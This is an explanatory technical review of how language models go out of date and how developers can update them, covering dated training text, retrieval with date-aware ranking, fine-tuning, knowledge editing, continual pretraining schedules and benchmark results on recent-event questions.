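Suppose that 80% of the text about a company's chief executive dates from before the latest appointment. The model then assigns a probability of about 80% to the former executive and about 20% to the new one, so the software usually picks the former, even though the new name is also in the weights. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, call this averaging.

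In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) tested which year's facts a model's answers matched best. They used Wikipedia tables to write 20,148 questions, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2, a Meta model with a cutoff of September 2022, gave answers that best matched the facts of 2019. The researchers then tried to get newer answers from it, either by adding "as of year 2022, the answer is" and five worked examples to each question, or by fine-tuning it on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers. To avoid teaching it new facts, they chose questions that it could already sometimes answer correctly for that year.

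| Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters | Score against 2022 answers | Score against the best-matching year |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Prompt naming 2022, with examples | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuned on 2022 answers | 27.9 | 55.4 |

The scores are F1, which here measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. In the right-hand column, an answer counts as good if it was true in any year from 2000 to 2023, and these scores hardly change. The model knew about as much as before but drew more of its answers from 2022. Two controls support that reading. Fine-tuning on answers from randomly chosen years did not make the model more current, and the gain was no larger on test questions that resembled the training questions.

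Most of the benefit came from the prompt alone, which takes almost no extra compute. But 27.9 is only half of 55.4, so for many questions the 2022 answer was either missing from the weights or stored too weakly to elicit, partly because the training data ended in September 2022. The model was easiest to steer to 2019, probably because little had yet been written about later years.

### Adding dates to the training text, or changing its order

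A developer can address averaging earlier, during training, by telling the model when each text was written. Dhingra and colleagues did this with T5, a Google model that fills in missing words. They trained one copy on news from 2010 to 2018 and another on the same articles with a label such as "year: 2014" in front of each passage. When asked who chaired the Federal Reserve in 2019, the model trained without labels named Janet Yellen, who had left in 2018, while the model trained with them named her successor, Jerome Powell.

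The labels raised F1 from 19.8 to 22.2 on questions about 2019 and 2020, the years after the training text ended, and lowered perplexity on news from those years from 14.37 to 13.58. These improvements are modest, and the labels mainly helped with facts that were still true. No model correctly answered questions about facts that had changed after 2018. Training only on the most recent year gave a much worse perplexity of 23.30, so discarding old text is not a good way to update a model.

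The labels also made updating easier. When Dhingra and colleagues continued training on a mixture of half 2019 news and half older news, the model with labels needed 10,000 steps to match one retrained for 300,000 steps on all the years. It forgot little about earlier years, whereas the model without labels got worse on them. This is probably because a fact labelled 2019 doesn't have to replace one labelled 2015.

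Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, changed the order of the text. They invented 25,000 or more people and wrote 1,000 short records for each, dated from 2000 to 2024, in which birthdays stay the same and employers change often. They trained small models on these records either in date order or shuffled. Models that read them in date order were good at the latest facts and poor at those from earlier years. They also needed 27% to 58% fewer steps to learn a new fact afterwards. Zhao and Zhu explain the saving with a formula for the number of steps:

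$$N \approx \frac{D}{\eta A \lVert g_0 \rVert_1}$$

*D* is how far the new answer's log-probability starts below the old one's, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and *A* is a constant fitted to the data. The last term is the size of the first gradient, which measures how strongly the loss on the new answer responds to small changes in the weights. In one pair of models, training in date order multiplied *D* by 1.27 and the gradient by 2.82. The formula therefore predicts a saving of about 55%, but the actual saving was 42%.

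They then applied the idea to Gemma-2-9B-it, a Google assistant from 2024, with 140 million tokens of continual pretraining. Afterwards it gave the current answer to 98% of undated questions, up from 42%. The data were very narrow, covering 5,324 facts of eight kinds, such as the coach of a team or the head of a government. The extra training drilled those facts as short questions and answers, whereas in an ordinary update the model has to extract facts from articles. The improvement over the original model also combines the effect of practising the facts with that of seeing them in date order. On the invented biographies, where order was the only difference, accuracy on undated questions was 93% after training in date order and 22% after training on the same records shuffled.

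Another test shows how averaging could break software. Zhao and Zhu invented 25,000 programming tools, each with 25 versions whose web addresses and input names change. When a question didn't name a version, a model trained on shuffled records gave the current value 26% of the time, compared with 98% for a model that had read the recent versions in order. When the question named the version, both were right at least 99.9% of the time. The shuffled model therefore knew the current value but usually gave another one when no version was named, and a program built on that answer would fail when it ran. Because the tools are invented, the 26% doesn't estimate how often real assistants make this mistake. But real assistants do sometimes give superseded answers, as GPT-5 did when Guan and colleagues tested it on revised medical guidelines.

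### How to date a model before deploying it

1. Write down the developer's stated cutoff, the end date of the training data and the release date, and keep their labels. For models sold in the EU, check the public summary of training content as well.
2. List the sources that the application depends on, such as a tax code, a set of clinical guidelines or a software library. Each needs its own date.
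3. If the weights are open, collect at least 100 pages from each source in monthly versions and find the month with the lowest average perplexity. Look at the size of the dip before rescaling.
4. If the weights are closed, write questions about facts that changed on known dates, with both the old and the new answer recorded. Turn off web search. Add questions about facts that never changed, to check that the later questions aren't simply harder.
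5. Use enough questions. With 100 per period and scores near 50%, a difference of less than about 14 points between two periods could be chance.
6. Ask each question twice, once without a date and once with today's date or the required version. If only the dated question gets the new answer, put the date in the prompt. If neither does, the model needs the information from outside or an update to its weights.
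7. For each source, record the last period in which the model reliably gives the new answer, and use that as its cutoff. Repeat the test whenever the developer replaces the model.

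## Supplying new facts by retrieval, fine-tuning or editing

If a model gives an old answer even when the question includes today's date, it needs the new fact. Retrieval is usually the best way to supply it. Retrieval did better than fine-tuning and knowledge editing in both direct comparisons described below, and it doesn't change the model's weights. But it depends on someone keeping the documents current, and on the model searching when it needs to and relying on the right documents.

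### How retrieval augmentation works

Before anyone asks a question, a program splits the documents into passages and stores them, with their dates, in an index. An embedding model, a small neural network, converts each passage into a list of numbers called a vector. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. Whenever a document changes, the operator has to index the new version and delete or relabel the old one.

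The system then handles each question in four steps:

1. Convert the question into a vector and find the passages whose vectors are closest to it. Some systems match keywords instead, or combine the two.
2. Rank these passages by relevance and, ideally, by date.
3. Insert the best few into the prompt, along with the date of each passage and today's date.
4. Have the model answer the question from this longer prompt.

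Similarity alone is a poor guide in the second step, because a sentence about a company's former chief executive matches the question about as well as one about the current one. In *RAG or Learning?*, Liu, Cao and Li therefore add a term for the date:

$$\text{score} = \alpha s + (1-\alpha)\,e^{-\Delta/\tau}$$

Here *s* is the similarity between the question and the passage, from 0 to 1. $\Delta$ is the number of days between the passage's date and the period the question asks about, or zero if the date falls within that period. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.75, so similarity counts for three quarters of the score, and $\tau$ to 180 days. They give the model the four passages with the highest scores.

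Take the question "Who was the world's richest person on August 20, 2025?" The researchers' collection has seven records of people taking that position, from January 2024 to September 2025. The records have almost the same wording, so suppose that each has a similarity of 0.8. These four then come out on top:

| Record | Days from August 20, 2025 | Date term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larry Ellison, September 10, 2025 | 21 | 0.890 | 0.822 |
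| Elon Musk, September 11, 2025 | 22 | 0.885 | 0.821 |
| Elon Musk, June 8, 2024 | 438 | 0.088 | 0.622 |
| Bernard Arnault, April 2, 2024 | 505 | 0.060 | 0.615 |

The right answer is Musk, who had held the position since June 2024, but his record ranks third. Ellison's ranks first because its date is closest to the one in the question, even though he took the position three weeks after that date. The formula measures how close a record is in time but not whether it was true on the date in question, so the model has to work out which of the four records applied on August 20. If two of the older records had matched the question just 0.02 better, Musk's would have dropped out of the top four. For facts that hold until something replaces them, it would be simpler and work better to discard any record from after the date in question and take the latest of the rest.

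### Fine-tuning on new facts

People who fine-tune a model on new facts usually train on the question-and-answer pairs several times over. Many use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix *W*, the corrected matrix is

$$W' = W + BA$$

where *B* is tall and narrow and *A* is short and wide. Their shared inner dimension, called the rank, limits how much the correction can express. With a rank of 8, the correction to a matrix of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. The operator can store the correction separately and remove it if the update goes wrong.

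Fine-tuning a model on new facts can make it less reliable about old ones. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* A hallucination is a false answer that the model presents as fact. They first sorted a large set of factual questions by whether PaLM 2-S, a Google model from 2023, knew the answers. For each question, they collected 10 answers generated from the most probable tokens and 160 generated with some randomness, and classed the fact as unknown if none was right. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested the copies on other questions.

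The copies learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. As they did learn them, their accuracy on the test questions fell in a nearly straight line:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

where *k* and *u* are the known and unknown facts the model has learned so far, each as a fraction of the training set. According to this formula, a model that has fully learned a set of known facts scores 44.2%, and one that has fully learned a set of unknown facts scores 28.6%. The damage reached facts that had been secure. After 50 passes through a training set of unknown facts, the model answered only 55.8% of the questions that the original had always got right.

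With early stopping, after 5 to 10 passes, that figure was 95.6%. Removing the unknown facts from the training data also prevented most of the harm. Neither remedy helps much when the goal of fine-tuning is to teach new facts, because one removes those facts and the other works largely by ending training before the model has learned them. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) mentions a possible cause of the harm in its review of later studies. After learning new facts, models gave the names in the new answers higher probabilities even in unrelated contexts.

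### Knowledge editing

Editing methods try to avoid this damage by changing only the weights that hold a particular fact. ROME, a much-tested method from 2022, changes a single matrix in the middle of the network. It treats the matrix as a lookup table. A vector $k_*$ that represents the subject goes in, and a vector carrying what the model associates with that subject comes out. The editing program finds an output vector, $v_*$, that makes the model give the new answer, and then alters the matrix so that $k_*$ produces it:

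$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ gives $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$, as intended. The matrix *C* summarises the input vectors produced by ordinary text, and the update uses it to limit changes to the outputs for those vectors. This protection is approximate, so each edit slightly disturbs other facts, and the disturbances can add up. Two later methods are designed to handle more edits. MEMIT spreads a batch of edits over several layers, while WISE stores edits in a separate copy of some weights and uses that copy only for questions that seem to need it.

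Editing also tends to erase facts about the past. Liu, Cao and Li used the editing method WISE to update a model each time the world's richest person changed, then asked it who was richest on five dates in 2024. It answered "Elon Musk" every time, which was right for two of the dates.

### Comparing the three approaches on the same facts

*RAG or Learning?* bases its main experiment on 513 facts from Wikipedia about events between January 2024 and October 2025, such as new chief executives and player transfers between sports teams. Single-date questions ask for one of these facts. Multi-date questions ask for several facts about one subject, such as everyone who was the world's richest person at some point in 2024, and multi-source questions combine facts about different subjects. Another 111 questions cover events before 2024, and 817 questions from an existing test check whether the model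 has kept its general knowledge. The table gives the percentage of questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly.

| Method | Single-date | Multi-date | Multi-source | Before 2024 | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 11.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 46.0 | 45.5 |
| ROME | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 | 44.9 |
| MEMIT | 8.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 25.2 | 42.6 |
| WISE | 11.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 46.9 | 46.5 |
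| LoRA fine-tuning | 71.2 | 4.1 | 10.2 | 35.1 | 40.3 |
| Plain retrieval | 80.3 | 39.9 | 17.0 | 10.8 | 45.4 |
| Retrieval with repeated searches | 64.5 | 47.3 | 32.2 | 6.3 | 48.0 |
| Time-aware retrieval | 92.4 | 63.8 | 61.0 | 50.5 | 50.6 |

None of the editing methods taught the model the new facts, and ROME and MEMIT also damaged its memory of old ones. LoRA came within ten points of plain retrieval on single facts but did very poorly on questions that required combining several. It also made the model forget some older knowledge, as expected from Gekhman and colleagues' results.

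Time-aware retrieval, the researchers' own system, uses dates when ranking passages. It also has the model identify the subjects and period in the question, searches for each subject separately, looks for missing evidence, and arranges everything on a timeline before the model answers. This takes several model calls per question. With GPT-4o, the system answered 96.3% of single-date questions correctly, compared with 92.0% when the date term was removed from the ranking. The date term made more difference on multi-source questions, where removing it lowered accuracy from 71.2% to 59.3%.

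These retrieval scores are probably close to the best such models can do, because the collection held 513 one-line facts and the researchers wrote the questions from those same facts. A real index contains long, repetitive and contradictory documents. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B are also old models, with cutoffs in 2023, and current models would probably be better at combining several facts.

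### Why plain retrieval failed on older facts

Plain retrieval lowered Llama's accuracy on events before 2024 from 46.0% to 10.8%. The collection held only facts from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers instructed the model to answer using only the retrieved facts. If it followed that instruction, it had no relevant facts to use for a question about 2014. The drop does not show forgetting, because retrieval doesn't change the model's weights.

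One of the researchers' tests supports this explanation. Their time-aware system has the model list relevant events from memory and adds them to the timeline with the retrieved facts. When they removed that step, GPT-4o's accuracy on older facts fell from 64.0% to 6.3%. With the step included, Llama got 56 of the 111 questions right, compared with 51 when it had no documents. That difference is too small to count as an improvement, but Llama no longer did worse than it did without documents.

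A system that searched only when necessary, or used the model's memory when the documents didn't cover the period, would probably avoid most of the fall too, but the experiment did not include one. The version with repeated searches let the model skip retrieval only for general questions unrelated to time. Anyone building such a system should therefore test it on older questions as well as new ones, and check that the prompt includes instructions for when the search finds nothing useful.

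### Half a million edits

A deployed model needs far more than 513 updates. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) tested much longer sequences of updates in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*. They compared versions of Wikidata, the database of facts that accompanies Wikipedia, from February to July 2024 and turned the changes into 506,035 question-answer pairs. They used these pairs, in eight batches, to update five open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

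ROME and MEMIT ruined the model within the first few hundred edits, which fits their poor results after 513 edits in the other experiment. WISE lasted longer, but within 10,000 edits its accuracy had fallen back to its level before editing. On this evidence, editing suits a handful of urgent corrections at most.

LoRA fine-tuning worked reasonably well for about the first 100,000 facts. Performance then declined until the models were no better than before the updates, and on some tests worse. Thede and colleagues largely prevented this decline by merging, which meant blending the new LoRA correction with the earlier one after each batch instead of continuing to train the earlier one. With merging, the models learned new facts more slowly at first but did better over the full sequence, with little forgetting of earlier updates.

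Retrieval did best overall. It was almost perfect on the original questions, but that means little because the index contained those questions with their answers. On reworded questions, which are a fairer test, the models got 79% right. They got 66% right when the questions were rewritten in the voice of a character such as a pirate or a detective. Retrieval also lost old facts in a sense, because accuracy on reworded questions from earlier batches fell as the index grew. The facts were all still in the index, but more irrelevant entries competed for the two places in the prompt.

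Retrieval hardly helped with questions that required two facts. To answer "Which company makes the product that podcasts are named after?", for example, the system needs to find that podcasts are named after the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod, but the question doesn't mention the iPod. Retrieval found both facts in only 10% of cases, and even then the models often failed to combine them. It helps if the model can read the results and search again. In *RAG or Learning?*, repeated searching nearly doubled scores on multi-source questions, from 17.0% to 32.2% for Llama and from 25.4% to 45.8% for GPT-4o.

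Retrieval also adds computation to every answer, while training is done once. In Thede and colleagues' experiment, retrieval at most doubled the time per answer. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as reading one, so training on a billion tokens of new text takes about as much as reading three billion. If retrieval adds 2,000 tokens to each prompt, it matches the computation used for training after about 1.5 million questions. A popular service passes that number quickly, but a small one may never reach it. This rough estimate leaves out the work of testing the updated model and repairing any damage.

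### Learning changed facts without damaging stable ones

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tests updates on both changed and stable facts, using four Wikipedia snapshots from November 2025 to February 2026. For each pair of consecutive snapshots, the researchers extracted 500 changed facts for training and 50 for testing. They also set aside 50 facts that stayed the same throughout. They then used each of eight methods to update Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, three times in a row.

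The eight methods, none of which is retrieval, fall into four groups. GEPA and ACE rewrite the model's instructions without changing its weights. The second group is ordinary supervised fine-tuning and SDFT, a form of it that also keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. GRPO and SDPO are reinforcement learning methods, in which the model tries several answers to a question and training makes the better ones more likely. Cartridges and In-place TTT compress whole articles into a form the model can use later.

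In the first version of the experiment, most methods that improved on changed facts got worse on stable ones. GEPA achieved the highest score on changed facts, 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its score on stable facts dropped from 0.32 to 0.26. It also had an unfair advantage, because the researchers tuned it on the same changed facts they used to test it. SDFT's score on stable facts fell by half, from 0.30 to 0.15. Only GRPO got slightly better at changed facts without a matching loss on stable ones. The compression methods made almost no difference.

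Many of the "changes", though, were just Wikipedia editors reformatting entries or reordering lists, which the program had counted as new facts. The researchers repeated the experiment after filtering out such cases, and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. Most of the losses on stable facts then disappeared, including SDFT's, but so did most of the gains on changed facts. Only GRPO and SDPO improved on changed facts, each scoring about 0.22 in the last month, compared with 0.17 for the original model. GRPO's score on stable facts didn't change, and SDPO's changed only a little.

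GRPO has the best record because it did well in both versions, but an improvement of 0.05 is only two or three questions out of 50. The failure of ordinary fine-tuning is weak evidence against the method in general, because the model went through its 500 facts only once, in about 16 small steps. Liu, Cao and Li used five passes and Thede and colleagues used ten, and Gekhman and colleagues found that new facts take many passes to learn. The 50 test facts may also not have been among the 500 training facts. In that case, no method except GEPA could have learned their answers directly, which would explain why all the gains were so small.

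### How well current assistants handle recent events

Commercial assistants with web search now answer most simple questions about the day's news correctly. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six of them every day for two weeks in February 2026. A model wrote the 2,100 five-option multiple-choice questions from each day's BBC reports in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, got 69.0%.

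These figures somewhat overstate the assistants' accuracy. On one day, the researchers also asked the questions without the answer options, and average accuracy fell from 87% to about 70%. BBC reports are also among the easier news reports to find on the web, directly or through other outlets covering the same story. Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79%, compared with about 90% in the other languages. Assistants answering in Hindi often relied on English sources that gave different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English sources gave 10% to 12%.

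Harder questions produce much lower scores. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected 144 questions about changing facts from three existing tests. Many require several searches, and one of the tests consists of questions that were revised until leading models failed. Web search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 48.6% to 70.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 34.0% to 64.6% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 26.4% to 49.3%. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B gained only two points, from 15.3% to 17.4%. On the easiest of the three tests, GPT-5.4 with search reached 85.7%. Neither study includes the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which may well do better.

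The two studies disagree about the main cause of errors. Suzgun and colleagues attribute 71.5% to searches that found either nothing useful or a source with different details, and only 3.3% to misreading the right source. Hu and colleagues found that the leading models usually had the evidence they needed but were misled by other documents. They checked this by rerunning the model with only the documents that contained the answer. If it succeeded, then failed again when the other documents were restored, they attributed the error to those documents.

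The difference probably comes from the questions. A news question usually asks for one detail from one article, so the main difficulty is finding the article. Hu and colleagues' questions involve facts with several published versions, so the model has to pick the one that applies. An operator whose users mostly ask for single facts should start by improving the search. If users ask for comparisons or histories, the operator should first look at how the model handles conflicting documents.

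### Outdated and conflicting documents

Old documents in an index can do more harm than irrelevant ones, because they contain a plausible answer to the question. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *HoH* to measure this. They compared monthly versions of Wikipedia to find sentences whose facts had changed, then gave models the current passage along with others. The table shows the effect of replacing one of two irrelevant passages with an outdated one. The remaining answers, which the table omits, were variants of "I don't know".

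| Model | Current passage and two irrelevant ones: right / wrong | Current, outdated and one irrelevant: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% / 4.3% | 81.1% / 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% / 4.9% | 66.9% / 18.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.2% / 4.1% | 54.5% / 19.9% |

The models had the current date, the date of each passage and an instruction to prefer recent information, but still often chose the old answer. When the search found only an outdated passage, they gave more wrong answers than when it found nothing relevant.

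Ranking documents by date removes some outdated results but also some current ones. Without date ranking, Ouyang and colleagues found the current document among the first five results for 87% of questions and an outdated one for 88%. When they ranked older documents lower, those figures fell to 70% and 50%. The order of passages in the prompt also affects accuracy, but the best order differs between models, so an operator has to test it on the model in use. With one irrelevant passage included, Llama 3.1 70B got 88% right with the newest passage first and 74% with the oldest first, while Qwen got 41% right with the newest first and 64% with the oldest first.

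Newer models seem to cope better with documents that are merely old. Hu and colleagues gave two recent models fixed sets of documents of increasing difficulty, and the table shows the models' accuracy.

| Documents in the prompt | GPT-5.4 mini | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Only those containing the answer | 70.8% | 70.1% |
| With outdated documents added | 64.6% | 63.9% |
| With outdated and off-target documents added | 55.6% | 61.8% |
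| With false and redated documents as well | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% |

An off-target document answers a slightly different question. For example, a recent page might name the artist with the most Album of the Year awards when the question covers everyone credited on the winning albums. Such a page is hard to reject by date because it is often newer than the correct page. The redated documents were old pages with a new publication date, as when a website republishes an old story.

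The models' answers depended heavily on the documents' dates and sources. Swapping the web addresses of true and false documents, without changing their text, lowered accuracy by 23.6 points. Hu and colleagues also tried having the model judge each document before answering. With the false documents and visible addresses, this raised GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6% and Qwen's to 59.0%, but lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's from 34.8% to 19.8%. It didn't help GPT-5.4 mini or Qwen when the documents were only outdated or off-target.

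A company that controls its own index can prevent much of this, though nobody can do the same for the open web. The company can record when each document came into force and when something replaced it, then exclude superseded documents from searches about the present and keep them for questions about the past.

### When a model ignores its sources or doesn't search

A model may answer from memory even when the right document is in its prompt. Suzgun and colleagues attribute 8% of all errors, and 21% of Gemini 3 Pro's, to models overriding what they had retrieved. In one case, an article gave the length of the India-Bangladesh border as 2,500 miles, but a model answered with the official figure of 4,096 kilometres, which is slightly longer. The researchers marked this wrong because the question was about the article, though a user might have preferred the official figure. Answering from memory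 does harm when the remembered figure is out of date.

Models can also follow the question over their sources when the two conflict. Suzgun and colleagues put small errors into questions about the news, such as crediting a statistic to the wrong organisation, and added "insufficient information" as an answer option. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 88% to 19% and Grok 4's from 96% to 70%. The sample was only 100 questions, all in English, but users often make similar errors because they misremember the news.

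The simplest failure is that the model doesn't search. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never used its search tool in Cipollone and colleagues' software tests, although it often needed newer information. When Suzgun and colleagues turned off web search for the questions from the US and Canada, accuracy fell by 31 points for GPT-5 and by 46 for Grok 4. The models still got between 51% and 61% right, partly because they could guess from background knowledge. To prevent such guessing, the instructions for writing questions in *LiveNewsBench* (2026) rule out anything answerable from knowledge available before a set date.

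A model can't reliably detect that a fact has changed since its cutoff, so it may not search for the current information. Operators can put today's date and the model's cutoff in the prompt, but it is safer to have the surrounding software automatically run a search for every question on topics that change often, such as prices, officeholders or regulations. Searching for every question on all topics would be excessive, because irrelevant articles made some models less accurate in the Daily Oracle tests.

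### What retrieval cannot supply

Retrieval works best when the answer is in one or two passages and the question contains the words needed to find them. It is much less suited to teaching a model a whole new subject. Suppose a programmer asks for an application in a framework that came out after the model's cutoff. The model can look up a function once it has learned that the function exists. But good code also depends on conventions scattered over hundreds of pages, and the model may not have learned enough to search for them. The two-fact questions in Thede and colleagues' experiment show the same problem on a small scale, because they left out the word needed for the search.

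All these experiments test facts, not how well a model writes or reasons about an unfamiliar subject, so the evidence on fluency is indirect. Lazaridou and colleagues found that common nouns contributed most to the rise in the stale model's perplexity, through small errors spread across the text. This suggests a limit to retrieval, since no short list of passages could correct all of those errors. To fix them, a developer has to train the model on a large amount of newer text.

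## How to run a continual pretraining update

Continual pretraining lets a developer train an existing model on newer text without starting from scratch. The developer has to choose a starting checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), the new text, how much old text to replay, a learning rate and a stopping point. The learning rate affects all the other choices.

Most of the evidence comes from moving a model from one dataset to another, or from English to German, rather than from one year's text to the next. These experiments show clearly how a model's loss behaves during an update, but they provide little evidence about how many recent facts it learns.

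### Raising the learning rate again

The learning rate, written $\eta$, sets how far the training program moves the weights at each step. Large steps learn quickly but overshoot, which keeps the loss higher than it could be. Small steps let the weights settle. Developers therefore usually start high and finish low. In the common cosine schedule, the rate rises in a straight line from zero to a peak, $\eta_{\max}$, and then falls along a curve:

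$$\eta_t = \eta_{\min} + \frac{\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min}}{2}\left(1+\cos\left(\pi\,\frac{t-t_1}{t_2-t_1}\right)\right)$$

Here *t* is the current step, and the learning rate falls from step $t_1$ to step $t_2$. The final rate, $\eta_{\min}$, is often a tenth of the peak. With a peak of 0.0003, the rate is 0.000165 halfway through the fall and 0.00003 at the end.

If a developer resumes training at the learning rate where the original run ended, a tenth of its peak, the new text changes the model slowly. The usual remedy is to raise the rate again (re-warming) and then lower it along another cosine curve (re-decaying).

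Gupta, Thérien and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, tested re-warming the learning rate on a 410-million-parameter model already trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile. They trained it further on 297 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer and more heavily filtered collection from similar sources. The re-warmed models ended with a lower loss on SlimPajama than either a model kept at a constant learning rate or one trained from scratch on SlimPajama alone. For the first 100 billion tokens, however, the constant-rate model was ahead, because the re-warmed models' learning rates were still high. A short update therefore needs a schedule in which the learning rate finishes decaying by the end of the update.

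Many of the same researchers then ran a larger study (Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues, 2024). *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* used models with 405 million and 9.6 billion parameters, again first trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile. To test a weak shift, the researchers continued training on 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama. To test a strong shift, they continued training the smaller model on 200 billion tokens of German web pages. They re-warmed its learning rate to half the original peak, the same peak or twice the peak. All three versions learned the new text much better than models held at a constant low or high rate. The constant-rate models never got a second decay, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from raising the rate and how much from lowering it again. Among the re-warmed models, higher peaks led to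 more learning and more forgetting.

Re-warming itself does some damage, because large steps push the weights away from the values they had settled at. Ibrahim and colleagues re-warmed a model and continued training it on the Pile, the same data it had been trained on before, and its loss on the Pile still rose by up to 0.1. When they trained on SlimPajama instead, the rise peaked at 0.35, a 42% increase in perplexity. Part of this rise fades as the learning rate falls, but recovery was slow even when training continued on the Pile. Without replay, the model's loss on the Pile was still 0.27 above its original level at the end of the SlimPajama run.

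The length of the warm-up hardly matters. Warm-ups lasting from zero to 2% of the run gave almost the same results after 50 billion tokens, although skipping the warm-up caused a brief spike in the loss.

Neither study separated documents by date or asked the models about recent events. SlimPajama (2023) probably contains some newer text than the Pile (2020), but the two also differ in filtering and mix of sources. Other experiments do divide text by date, including the monthly updates in TiC-LM and the work of Öncel and colleagues.

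### Which checkpoint to start from

A developer who saved a checkpoint before the learning rate decayed should usually start the update from it. In *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with different amounts of learning rate decay, then trained them on a new dataset. Models with less decay reached a lower final loss on the new data, with or without re-warming. They advise publishers of open-weight models to release an undecayed version as well. The advantage shrinks if the developer cares more about keeping the loss low on old text than about learning the new text.

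An undecayed checkpoint should also come from late in pretraining. Gupta and colleagues got worse results on both old and new data when they started from earlier checkpoints, probably because those had been trained on less text.

Some schedules are designed to leave such a checkpoint behind. The learning rate warms up, usually falls to a moderate level, and then stays constant for as long as new text keeps arriving. When the developer wants a model to release, training branches off and the rate falls quickly. Ibrahim and colleagues used this curve for the final fall:

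$$\eta_t = \eta_{\text{const}}\left(\frac{\eta_{\min}}{\eta_{\text{const}}}\right)^{\frac{t-t_3}{t_4-t_3}}$$

where $\eta_{\text{const}}$ is the constant rate and the fall lasts from step $t_3$ to step $t_4$. The developer releases the decayed branch and keeps the checkpoint from just before $t_3$ for the next update, which can then start without re-warming.

Developers already train this way. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model with decayed branches ending at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens. Test scores rose quickly each time the decay began. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, DeepSeek started its coding model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, from an undecayed checkpoint of DeepSeek-V2 and trained it on 6 trillion more tokens with 30% replay.

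Controlled comparisons have been done at a smaller scale. Ibrahim and colleagues trained 405-million-parameter models on three successive portions of SlimPajama and found that constant-phase schedules did about as well as repeated cosine schedules. The kind of data stayed the same in that test, but *Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025) changed it, training a 570-million-parameter model on English web pages, then computer code, then German, with 100 billion tokens of each. The constant-phase schedule did better than repeated re-warming on standard language tests.

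The shape of the final learning rate decay may also matter. In a preliminary comparison over 100 billion tokens, *WSM* (2025) got the best test scores by multiplying the rate by $1-\sqrt{x}$, where *x* is the fraction of the decay completed. This halves the rate in the first quarter of the decay and leaves the rest for smaller steps.

Anyone updating somebody else's open-weight model usually has only the checkpoint saved after the learning rate was decayed. The release may also lack the optimizer state, the running averages that the training program uses to scale each adjustment to the weights. This is a minor problem, since researchers at NVIDIA found a negligible difference between loading the old state and starting a new one.

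### Choosing the new text, and NVIDIA's recipe

The developer should keep the subjects of the new text mixed throughout the run. Ibrahim and colleagues got poor results when they trained a model on SlimPajama one source at a time. Web crawls contain many old copies of revised pages, so the developer should also select documents by the date of their content and keep only the latest version of each page.

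Recent, high-quality text may run short. Training on it several times helps up to a point, but *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that repeating a dataset too many times eventually raised the loss. Earlier formulas had predicted that the loss would only level off.

The order of the text also matters. In *Reuse, Don't Retrain*, Parmar, Satheesh and colleagues (2024) continued training an NVIDIA model with 15 billion parameters that had already been trained on 8 trillion tokens. They first used a mixture close to the original data, with more weight on high-quality sources, then switched to one that added questions with answers and gave more weight to subjects where the model was weak. The table shows how the average score on four tests improved as they built up this recipe. Every run after the first row used 300 billion tokens.

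| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 48.9 |
| Continued on the original data mixture | 51.5 |
| Questions and answers mixed in throughout | 53.4 |
| Questions and answers only in the last 50 billion tokens | 54.3 |
| Better weighting of sources in both stages | 55.4 |
| Learning rate falls to 1% of its starting value instead of zero | 55.7 |
| Change of mixture tied to the learning rate | 56.1 |

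The final score is 4.6 points (9%) higher than the 51.5 from continuing on the original data. The last two steps added only 0.3 and 0.4 points, which could be chance, since one of the four tests has 164 problems. The gain from the new mixtures is more convincing, and over half of it came from mathematics questions in Spanish, Japanese and Thai, where the score rose from 34.7 to 46.1.

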